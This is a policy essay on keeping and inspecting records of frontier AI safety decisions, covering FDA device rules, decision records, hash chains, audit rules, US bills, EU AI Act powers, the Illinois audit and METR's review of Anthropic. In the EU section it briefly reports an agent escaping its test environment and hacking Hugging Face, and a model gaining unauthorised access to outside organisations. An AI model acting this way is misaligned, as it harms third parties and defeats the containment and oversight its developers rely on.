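Medical devices that use generative AI accept open-ended inputs and give variable answers (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). The possible inputs and outputs may be too numerous to test, according to MedTech Dive. The FDA is therefore considering an approach based on how clinicians qualify. A device would first undergo standard tests of its knowledge and safety. The manufacturer would then confirm its performance in clinical conditions, for example by running it alongside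 real care without letting it affect patients. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* asked for comments by October 2026 and doesn't set policy.

Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that acceptance criteria should come from the design inputs, but that the FDA's paper doesn't discuss how a manufacturer should write inputs for a device whose outputs vary. Any file for a frontier model would have the same gap.

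The FDA also avoids the hardest case, which is regulating the developer of the underlying model. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the device maker must evaluate the finished device and not the underlying model. The quality regulation also doesn't apply to companies that make only components. If a symptom-checking app ran on Birch, the app's maker would need a design file, but Birch's developer would not.

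Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that this is a problem because the underlying model can determine which requests a device refuses and which version is running, while the device maker may have little access to information about the model. The FDA's possible solution is a voluntary "master file", which would let Birch's developer send confidential information directly to the agency and let the app's maker refer to it with the developer's permission.

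For catastrophic risks, frontier developers can do better by basing design inputs on harms instead of uses. A limit on how often Birch helps novices break into hospital computers makes sense whether customers use Birch for translation or programming. This works only for harms the developer has thought of, so the file would be much less informative about unexpected ones.

### Abilities discovered after training

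An AI developer can't specify a model's capabilities in advance the way engineers specify how fast a pump can deliver a drug, because the developer learns much of what the model can do by testing it after training.

This weakens the comparison less than it might seem to. The developer can still sign off on its thresholds before it tests the model and record in advance what it will do if the model crosses one. Device makers also have to update their risk analysis whenever they discover a new hazard.

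The FDA has asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a generative AI device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, but Lenz has found the agency reluctant to do so in practice. This approach would suit catastrophic risks poorly in any case. Monitoring can reveal a slow decline in accuracy in time to correct it, but the first sign of a dangerous hacking ability might be a successful attack.

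### Constant updates

Design controls assume "a fairly static risk profile", according to *Towards regulatory compliant lifecycle for AI-based medical devices in EU* (2024), which presents industry views. AI products, however, can change every few weeks. The FDA addresses this with the predetermined change control plan, which lets a manufacturer obtain permission for future changes when it first applies to sell a device. The agency proposed the idea in 2019 and authorised the first plans in 2020, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022.

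The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan contain:

- a description of the planned changes;
- the method for developing, testing and introducing them;
- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

A manufacturer that follows its authorised plan doesn't need new permission for each change, even if the software retrains automatically. If the manufacturer departs from the plan, FDA guidance generally treats the device as adulterated, and the agency can seek a seizure or a court order.

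Birch's developer could write a similar plan for monthly updates to its filter. Before each update, it would repeat the 200 hacking attempts on the new filter and keep the old one if 5% or more got through. An inspector could then compare every update with the plan.

The method would not cover a new round of training meant to make Birch more capable in general. King & Spalding's *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices* quotes an FDA draft under which a plan should contain "only a few, specific modifications that can be verified and validated". General training would therefore need a full new review, which is sensible because such training is the change most likely to produce dangerous new abilities.

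Lenz notes that the quality regulation requires new verification after a design change, but a generative AI device's performance can drift without a distinct change. The app's maker might also not know that Birch's developer had altered the model. The FDA has asked whether contracts and technical controls could help manufacturers detect such updates.

### Evidence from inspections

There is little direct evidence of how well the design history file works. The recalls that persuaded Congress to act in 1990 show that device design needed more control, but they don't show that the file provided it. In 2024 the FDA described the old quality rules as effective, but it was judging its own regulation and didn't compare devices made under the rules with devices made without them. Raji and colleagues credit auditable processes and design controls in industries such as aerospace and medicine with dramatically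 improving safety. They don't separate the file's effect from the effects of testing, approval and inspection.

In the first inspections under the new regulation, between February and mid-April 2026, violations connected with corrective actions (the steps a company takes to remove the cause of a defect) were the fourth most common type, according to RAPS. Rankings like this show where inspectors find faults in companies' quality systems, but not whether companies with better design files make safer devices, or whether investigators with access to a file find the cause of a failure sooner.

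## Proposals to record safety decisions for later audit

The device file had to list the people at a design review, but not their objections. A decision record, written when a company makes a safety decision, would include any objections. No law requires frontier developers to write one. Researchers have proposed related records since 2020, and a bill in Congress would require developers to keep some of the evidence.

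### What goes into a decision record

A complete record has seven parts:

- the question, stated narrowly enough to have an answer;
- the decision-makers, by name, and how each of them voted;
- the evidence they had, including its known weaknesses;
- the alternatives they considered and their reasons for rejecting them;
- any dissent, preferably in the dissenter's own words;
- the conditions they attached, with a person and a deadline for each;
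- the time of the decision and the time of writing.

The evidence recorded for a decision should include only what the decision-makers had at the time. If a researcher discovers in April that a filter fails in Portuguese, that finding belongs in a new entry, not in the entry for a February decision. This rule also protects the decision-makers from later blame for ignoring a result that didn't exist yet.

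In February 2027, the imaginary release committee for Birch argued about the launch in messages that disappeared after 24 hours. If the committee had kept a decision record, the entry might read:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Should we release Birch 1.0, with filter version 3, to all customers on 1 March 2027? |
| Decision-makers | Yes: T. Brandt (chief technology officer), H. Moss (head of product), D. Varga (head of research). No: L. Perrin (head of safety). |
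| Evidence | The filtered model helped novices break into test computers in 8 of 200 attempts (4%). Our limit is 5%. The 95% confidence interval is about 2% to 8%. Novices had one hour per attempt, and we haven't tried longer attempts. The outside laboratory recommends a larger test. |
| Alternatives | Delay to 15 March and run 800 more attempts: rejected because we expect a competitor to launch first. Release to 300 vetted customers only: rejected because we have promised general access in March. |
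| Dissent | Perrin: "We set a limit so that we wouldn't argue about it after the test. This result doesn't show that we are under it." The majority replied that the measured rate is below the limit and that account monitoring should catch repeated misuse. |
| Conditions | Varga will run the 800 attempts by 15 March. If more than 50 of all 1,000 succeed, Brandt will block hacking-related requests the same day. |
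| Time | Decided on 22 February 2027 at 16:10. Written at 16:50. All four confirmed the text by 17:30. |

As with Alder, the true rate could be above the limit. If it were 6%, the testers would still see eight or fewer successes about one time in seven. Perrin and the majority could therefore disagree in good faith about the same figure.

In its public transparency report, the company could state only that Birch stayed below its hacking threshold with safeguards and that an outside laboratory took part. A reader would think the test had settled the matter and would not learn of the laboratory's advice, the vote, the competitor or the promised follow-up test. With the full entry, an investigator could ask Varga for the result of the 800 attempts and ask Brandt what happened next.

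### Audit trails, safety cases and outside audits

Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and colleagues proposed audit trails for AI in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020). An audit trail is a linked series of records from which an outsider can reconstruct what a company did and why. They observed that AI systems lacked traceable logs of how people had defined the problem and designed, developed and run the system, which made it hard to hold anyone to later claims about the system. They recommended that standards bodies work with industry and academics on audit-trail requirements for safety-critical uses of AI.

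One of the proposal's precedents was the flight recorder, which captures what an aircraft and its crew did but not why the airline's managers kept the aircraft in service. The proposal went further, because developers would also have recorded the choices they made before building a system. It left the standards bodies to decide exactly what the records would contain. In the same year, Raji and colleagues proposed a design history file for AI, for use by companies' own auditors.

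By 2025, proposals for frontier AI concentrated on letting outsiders check a developer's claims. In September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom commissioned a group of academics to advise California. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach. It called for developers to publish more about matters such as pre-release testing, and for independent ways to verify their safety claims and risk assessments. Its eight principles cover disclosure, outside evaluators, whistleblowers and incident reports, but none addresses how long a company should keep its evidence.

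A safety case is a more structured record, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence attached to each claim. Industries such as nuclear power already use safety cases. *Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety* (2025), by researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute, argues that frontier developers should write them too. Birch's safety case might claim that the release won't make large cyberattacks much more likely. It would support this with a narrower claim, that the filtered model rarely helps novices, and cite the 8 in 200 as evidence. The developer would keep the argument and the evidence, and each version of the case if it made updates after release.

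A safety case is one-sided by design, since its purpose is to justify a conclusion. Some methods require its writers to list "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false, and Perrin's objection would belong on that list. Even then, the safety case would not show which executives read the argument or whether they found it convincing. It is better to cite the safety case in the evidence section of a decision record.

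*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage and another group of colleagues, defines such auditing as rigorous checking by third parties with secure access to information that the developer doesn't publish. It describes four levels of assurance. The lowest is an audit of particular systems over a limited time, and the highest is continuous verification that could withstand attempts to deceive the auditors.

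An auditor who arrives in June can examine a February decision only if the developer has kept the test results and records of its deliberations. Continuous verification reduces this dependence because the auditor can collect evidence as the developer produces it.

### Making later changes visible

An investigator also needs to know whether anyone has rewritten an entry since the decision. A tamper-evident record makes changes detectable, though it doesn't prevent them. The usual technique is a hash chain, in which the company calculates each entry's hash, a short code, from its text and the previous entry's hash. Changing one entry therefore changes its hash and every later one.

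A toy rule shows the effect. Each entry has a number, and its code is the last three digits of 787 times the sum of that number and the previous entry's code. Suppose the follow-up test brings Birch's total to 57 successes in 1,000 attempts, which is over the limit. A manager then tries to hide Perrin's objection by changing the vote from 3–1 to 4–0.

| Entry | Number | Original calculation | Original code | Code after the change |
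|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. First test: 8 successes | 8 | (0 + 8) × 787 = 6,296 | 296 | 296 |
| 2. Vote: 3–1, later changed to 4–0 | 31, later 40 | (296 + 31) × 787 = 257,349 | 349 | 432 |
| 3. All tests: 57 successes | 57 | (349 + 57) × 787 = 319,522 | 522 | 843 |

The manager altered only the second entry, but the third code changed as well, so anyone who knows that the chain should end in 522 can see that something is wrong. With this toy rule, a forger could easily find a different entry that produces the same code. A real system would use a function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a 64-character code, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different entry that produces the same SHA-256 code.

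A company that holds the only copy of the chain can still alter an entry and recalculate every later code, so it needs to give a code to someone outside the company. The laboratory that tested Birch could store the code 522 without learning anything about the vote, as long as the company mixes a secret random number into each entry. Otherwise, someone could guess a short entry and check the guess against the code.

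A trusted timestamp does this more formally. The company sends the hash to a timestamping service, which adds the time and signs the result. The signature proves the entry existed by then. If a criminal attacks a hospital in June and the entry has a stamp from 22 February, the company can't have written it in response to the attack.

Write-once storage prevents anyone, including administrators, from overwriting or deleting an entry before a set date. It complements a hash chain, which can reveal that an entry is missing but can't restore it. The company could keep names in a separate file and put only that file's hash in the chain, so that it could delete the names when privacy law requires without breaking the chain.

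None of this proves that an entry was true or that the record is complete. A tester could have typed 8 when the logged figure was 14, and the false figure would still get a valid timestamp. The committee could have left out Perrin's objection, settled the matter by telephone beforehand, or kept two chains and later produced the more flattering one.

Companies can make such omissions harder to hide. An entry can include a hash of the raw test logs, so that an auditor can recount the successes. The dissenter can sign the entry, and an outside party can hold the hashes of all entries in a single numbered series. A fixed list of decisions that require an entry would also help, because an auditor who knows the launch date could then ask for the missing entry.

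### What auditors and brokers must keep

American financial law already requires auditors to preserve evidence of disagreement. In late 2001, staff at the accounting firm Arthur Andersen destroyed documents about their client Enron, a collapsing energy company. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) then wrote Rule 2-06 of Regulation S-X. The rule requires auditors of public companies to keep their working papers for seven years after they finish an audit, along with related memos, letters and electronic messages that contain conclusions, opinions, analyses or financial data. Anyone who knowingly and wilfully breaks the rule faces up to ten years in prison.

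Rule 2-06 covers both documents that support the auditor's final conclusion on a significant matter and documents that are inconsistent with it. It specifically includes records of how the auditors resolved differences in professional judgement. If a similar rule applied to Birch, the company would have to keep the laboratory's recommendation and Perrin's objection because they conflict with its final conclusion.

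AS 1215, a standard of the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, also requires auditors to document their work so that an experienced auditor with no connection to the job can understand what they did, found and concluded. The audit file must show who did the work, who reviewed it and when, and it must cover disagreements over final conclusions on significant matters. The team now has 14 days after releasing its report to assemble the file, down from 45. After that, it can't remove anything, and anyone who adds a document must record their name, the date and the reason.

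The audit documentation rules in AS 1215 are an imperfect precedent for AI developers. Auditors check another company's claims, so their files are more like those of an outside AI evaluator than a developer's own. Auditors are also licensed and inspected, and there are agreed standards for much of what they check. But AS 1215 shows that a regulator can define a good record by what an outsider could learn from it, without prescribing every field.

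Stockbrokers have a broader and more technical duty. SEC Rule 17a-4 requires them to keep communications about their business for at least three years. A broker can't avoid keeping a message by deciding that it didn't concern a "key" decision, as a signatory of the EU Code might.

The SEC long required brokers to keep electronic records in write-once storage. Since 2023, brokers have been able to use a system that instead lets staff change records but logs every change and deletion, including who made it and when, so that an inspector can recreate the original. This alternative would suit AI developers, whose technical documents change constantly.

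### Retention in the FRONTIER Act

Congress is considering several frontier AI bills, none of which has become law. H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is the most specific about record retention. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it at its introduction on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and license independent verifiers to assess the largest developers.

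The bill's size tests differ from those in state law. A large developer would need over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. For a very large developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. Three retention rules depend partly on these categories:

| Record | Who must keep it | Period | Fine for failing to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unredacted report of the annual outside audit | Large developer | While a frontier model of the developer is deployed, plus five years | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
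| Text redacted from a published document | Any frontier developer | At least five years from publication | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| Verifier's assessment reports and supporting materials | Very large developer and verifier | At least five years after the assessment | None listed for the developer |

The rule on redacted text improves on California's, which Counsel Stack reproduces, because it states when the five-year retention period begins and requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. The fine also covers any violation of the section that contains the first two rules, so losing the records would be punishable on its own.

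The retention period for audit reports lasts as long as "a frontier model of such developer" is deployed, which could mean any of the developer's frontier models, not only those the auditor examined. On that reading, a developer that always had a frontier model deployed could never discard a report.

The third rule comes closest to preserving the evidence behind a decision. It requires both the verifier and the developer to keep a copy of materials "supporting the report", but a developer could read that as excluding materials that contradict the report, which the SEC's rule for auditors expressly includes. The bill doesn't list breaking the rule as a punishable violation, although the Attorney General could seek a court order to enforce it and a verifier could lose its licence. The rule also wouldn't apply to Birch's developer, whose annual revenue of $800 million is too low.

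The bill would create a dated record of safety exchanges between very large developers and their verifiers. The verifier would send its report and recommended corrections to the developer and the Under Secretary. The developer would have 14 days to say what it will do about the recommendations, and the verifier would then have seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough. The Under Secretary would receive a summary of the findings, including that opinion, within 30 days after the developer receives the report. If the verifier thought a filter inadequate and the company launched anyway, the record would show it. An objection from the company's head of safety would appear only if the verifier chose to mention it.

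The bill doesn't require a decision record. A developer's framework must describe how it reviews test results when deciding whether to deploy a model, and its transparency report must cover the assessments, their results and the role of outsiders. Neither document has to name the people who decided or give the alternatives they rejected. By contrast, a final order from the Secretary of Commerce telling a developer to stop using a dangerous model must set out the factual basis and principal reasons in writing.

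These clauses may change. Representative Lori Trahan released a summary of an updated bill on 19 November, as Targeted News Service reported. Hashim, Irwin and Ford note in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that Representative Jay Obernolte, who co-led the original, hasn't formally joined the new version.

### The other federal proposals

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime that relies on independent verifiers, and they mention no retention rule. Licensing would still create a file, because developers would have to submit something for approval, and the regulator would keep its copy even if a developer deleted its own. How much auditors could learn from that file would depend on whether the application had to include rejected alternatives and internal objections.

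The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. The government could then keep its own test results. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reporting and greater transparency among the duties, but not record retention. The draft would also let a Commerce Department body require developers to limit how fast capabilities grow and to maintain "meaningful human oversight" of AI research. Either requirement would be hard to enforce without records of which changes people had approved.

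The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is an earlier discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan, dated 2 June. It would require large developers to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report incidents and submit to outside audits, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The draft's most important effect on records might be indirect, because it could override the three state frontier laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The states' five-year rule for redacted text could then disappear unless the federal law replaced it. None of the three later bills would override stronger state laws.

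Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, a narrower bill, would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). A developer whose model met the department's thresholds would have to report a newly discovered hacking ability even if it had not yet hurt anyone. The bill could therefore produce earlier records, which would establish the date by which the company knew of the ability.

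In October 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to DiMolfetta (2026). The proposal is relevant to the "decision-makers" part of a decision record. If an AI agent chose Birch's training data and a manager approved 300 such choices in one click, an entry that named only the manager would be misleading. A company would need logs of its agents' actions to disclose this accurately, and no frontier law now requires it to keep them.

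Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has given some developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Those developers will therefore need well-organised records before Congress acts.

### Objections to decision records

The most serious objection is that people will write less candidly. If Perrin expects a hospital's lawyers to read her words, she may soften them, or the committee may settle the question in private conversation and record only the result. Device makers made a similar argument when the FDA proposed to let inspectors read internal audit reports.

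Experience in finance supports part of the objection. In September 2022, the SEC fined 16 Wall Street firms a total of more than $1.1 billion, mainly because their staff had discussed business in text messages that the firms didn't keep. A strict duty to keep messages had pushed some conversations to unrecorded channels, or at least hadn't prevented the move.

A decision record requires less than the brokers' rule, because the committee can argue freely and write down only each person's final position and main reason. Some members will still hold back, but dissenters have a reason to want the record, since it later shows that they gave a warning. Legal privilege could protect franker discussion, but it would make investigators' work somewhat harder.

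Another objection is that companies will write the records for show. A committee could enter "We considered all relevant risks" 40 times a year, perhaps using a language model to draft each entry. The sample entry is harder to fake because it includes a number, a deadline and the name of the person responsible. An auditor could pick three entries at random, check the numbers against the test logs and ask whether the conditions were met. Lawmakers should also choose AS 1215's approach over a word limit, because an outsider can't reconstruct a decision from boilerplate.

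The objection about delay depends on how many decisions need a record. The sample entry might take two people an hour each, mostly to agree on the wording. A company that made 50 such decisions a year would spend about 100 hours on them, which is trivial for a frontier developer. A duty that covered every change to the training code would be unworkable, especially when agents make thousands of changes a day. A sensible list of decisions to record might include releasing a model, starting to use it widely inside the company, raising a risk limit, removing a safeguard and proceeding after a failed test.

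In an emergency, such as attackers exploiting a flaw in Birch's filter, the engineers should fix the problem before anyone writes an entry. The law could allow 24 hours for writing the entry, which would show when the fix was made and when the entry was written. A launch is rarely that kind of emergency. Perrin had asked for two weeks of testing, and an hour spent recording why the committee refused would not have changed the launch date.

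## Who may inspect the records

A record helps to hold a company to account only if someone outside the company can obtain it. Suppose Birch's release committee had kept the decision record set out in the previous section. The company could have stored it for ten years without any outsider learning that the head of safety voted against the release. Outsiders can get five main forms of access:

| Form of access | What an outsider would learn about Birch's release | Main weakness |
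|---|---|---|
| Summary | Birch stayed below its hacking threshold, and an outside laboratory took part | The company chooses what to include |
| Redacted copy | How the committee reached its decision, with the test figures blacked out | The company chooses what to hide, but the gaps are visible |
| Unredacted copy | The 8 successes in 200 attempts, the vote and the objection | The reader sees only the document supplied |
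| On-site reading | The test logs, earlier drafts and related files | The company may forbid copying |
| Interviews with staff | What the committee discussed but never wrote down | Memories fade, and staff may fear for their jobs |

This order runs only roughly from weakest to strongest. Someone reading on site can usually see more but has no copy to compare with what the company produces years later. Interviews are most useful to an investigator who has already read the documents and can tell when an answer contradicts them.

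### What the EU can demand

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over its documentation and any other information the Commission needs to assess compliance. The request must state its purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. The AI Office might ask Birch's developer for the results of every hacking test before March 2027 and an account of how the committee approved the release. The company couldn't produce messages that had disappeared, but it would be giving the Commission false information if it replied that nobody had objected.

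Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission may appoint independent experts and request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The experts could repeat the 200 hacking attempts and compare their result with the company's. But they would probably be testing a later version of Birch, because neither article requires the company to keep the original.

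The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently ignores a request, refuses access to a model, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so Birch's developer could owe up to $24 million.

National authorities will have wider access to the files on high-risk systems once the rules for those systems apply. Article 74 entitles them to the provider's full documentation and the datasets it used for training and testing. They can also obtain source code, but only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. Article 21 gives them access to the logs that the provider controls. A provider that gives a national authority misleading information can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

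General EU product law also lets these authorities enter business premises and inspect them without notice. Articles 91 and 92 don't expressly let the Commission do this or question employees in person. An inspector could therefore arrive unannounced at a small firm that sells a hiring tool, while the Commission would have to write to a frontier model developer.

### Requests since August 2026

Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, says the AI Office took a very cooperative approach before enforcement began. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the first formal requests, in late August, covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and that Commissioner Henna Virkkunen did not name the companies. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) puts the number of providers at more than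 30. It also describes separate questions on copyright and transparency, aimed especially at companies that had not joined voluntary talks with the Office or had not published the required summary of their training content.

Some of the questions concerned two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Office sent these requests after it judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Uuk says the Commission also asked in November about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

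Legal experts dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents. One reason is that the Act excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release, and the OpenAI agent was in a test when it escaped. Stan (2026) claims in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but because of the same exclusion, that power may depend on whether the company intends to sell the model.

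The Commission can also take stronger measures. On 11 September its spokesman said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). It doesn't appear to have done so yet, evaluated a model under Article 92 or fined a provider. The November open letter that Uuk summarises urged the EU to follow its requests with the full range of these measures.

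### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the only state whose frontier law requires a developer to give an outsider access to its records every year. A large frontier developer must hire a third party to audit its compliance annually, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Birch's developer might therefore not receive its first audit report until late 2028, well over a year after the model's release.

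The audit covers only the section of the Act that sets duties on frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal risks, false statements and redactions. It leaves out the separate duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers, although the auditor would still check whether the framework explains how the developer responds to incidents. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audit more broadly, as covering compliance with the Act's requirements generally.

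Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays for the audit but can't make any payment depend on the result. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting specialists in frontier model safety. Latham & Watkins expect few candidates to qualify at first, because financial auditors may lack the technical knowledge and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. The Act doesn't require developers to change auditors periodically, so an auditor that hopes to be rehired has some reason to be lenient, even though its fee can't depend on the result.

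The developer must give the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including the unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. This should include the figure of 8 in 200 if the developer redacted it from Birch's report. The auditor could reasonably ask for the test results and any minutes to check whether the company reviewed the results before release, as its framework promised. The Act doesn't mention interviews, but an auditor would struggle to assess whether senior staff have real authority without talking to them.

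A developer that gives an auditor access to its records may, for security, require the auditor to work on its premises and keep the material confidential. It can also bar the auditor from taking notes and from copying, retaining or removing documents. These rules protect secrets, but they could leave the auditor with little evidence to support its conclusions if someone later challenged them. The SEC requires accountants to keep their working papers for seven years, but the Illinois Act sets no retention period for AI auditors.

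The report must contain:

- whether the developer has substantially complied;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for better compliance;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including which senior staff are responsible and how much power they have;
- the names of the people involved in the audit;
- the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts its staff have;
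- the methods it used and the nature of the information it reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

The developer must keep an unredacted copy of the auditor's report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. Within 30 days of receiving the report, it must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The Act doesn't require the developer to follow the auditor's recommendations. But if the auditor found that the developer had broken its own framework, the Attorney General could use that finding to seek a penalty.

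The law firm Cooley warns companies that reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" by exposing gaps between policy and practice. Audits are meant to expose such gaps, but the warning shows why a developer would want to redact heavily.

If Illinois designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document with substantially equivalent or stricter requirements, including outside audits, a developer can comply with that instead of the state requirements.

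### Can Illinois read the full report?

DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) concludes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted audit report. The Act's text supports this reading, since one clause requires developers to give the Attorney General and the agency access to the report on request, but "with redactions".

That clause is puzzling, because both offices should already have the redacted copy. The state could give the clause some purpose by arguing that its copy should have fewer redactions than the public one. The Act allows only "necessary" redactions, and hiding a trade secret from an official who must keep it confidential is harder to justify than hiding it from competitors. This argument is plausible, but it would entitle the state only to a less redacted report, not to the whole text.

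Another clause exempts from public-records requests "any unredacted version" of the report held by the agency or the Attorney General, as well as any auditors' working papers they obtain. The Illinois General Assembly therefore seems to have expected some unredacted material to reach the state, for example from a cooperative developer or through a lawsuit. DLA Piper correctly says that the Act creates no explicit right, but that doesn't rule out the state compelling disclosure by other means.

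The Illinois bill, as it stood before final passage, preserved rights and remedies under other laws. The state's consumer fraud law lets the Attorney General demand documents and question people under oath when investigating suspected deception. The Attorney General might obtain the audit report this way when investigating whether Birch's developer had misled customers about safety. If the Attorney General sued under the frontier law itself, the ordinary rules for gathering evidence in civil cases would also apply.

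### Investigators in California and New York

Neither SB 53 nor New York's amended law gives officials an express right to read a developer's unpublished files, but the two states' Attorneys General have broader powers under general law.

Section 11181 of California's Government Code lets the head of a state department, including the Attorney General, issue subpoenas for documents and testimony during an investigation. If a company refuses, the state can ask a court to order it to comply. The Attorney General could use this power to demand the unredacted text of Birch's transparency report, the 200 test transcripts, and testimony from the head of safety.

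Section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law gives the state's Attorney General a comparable power to subpoena evidence before filing a lawsuit. The section covers repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in business, so misleading statements in several transparency reports would fit it better than a single late incident report, which might be a weak basis for an inquiry.

These powers are broader than any in the frontier laws, but investigators need a reason to suspect a violation and can't use them for routine checks. A company can also ask a court to narrow or cancel a subpoena. A subpoena can't recover test transcripts that the company lawfully deleted before it could foresee a dispute.

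SB 53 gives government bodies few means of verifying companies' claims, although *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, describes the statute as empowering them to do so. The report itself concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

### METR's access to Anthropic

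Some developers voluntarily let outsiders read their internal records. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it between 12 August and 29 October 2026. They conducted about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

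METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was highly uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's published assessment. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that the evaluators could freely share their broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It published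 a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

Readers could still check part of the argument and see how much the answer depends on the method. METR's main benchmark analysis gave an acceleration of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other choices of method gave 1.1 to 2.9. Adding models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said this gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. But nobody outside can reread the interviews or test the guess of 80%.

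The clearest benefit came from comparing the public and private versions of one document. Anthropic's public risk report for August said that AI had significantly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of 2. METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall speed-up could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public sentence was arguably accurate, but it hid how close the estimate was to 2.

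In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had crossed the early-warning threshold in Anthropic's own safety rules. Someone who read only the public report would have had much less reason to suspect this.

The contract behind such a review affects how much readers can infer from it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms. They read only Anthropic's internal report, and the company could redact their review or veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But a company with a veto could suppress a critical review and the public might never know it existed,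 which would be much more damaging than a redaction the evaluator may disclose.

Critics doubt that voluntary access can restrain a developer. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has only authority that the company can revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

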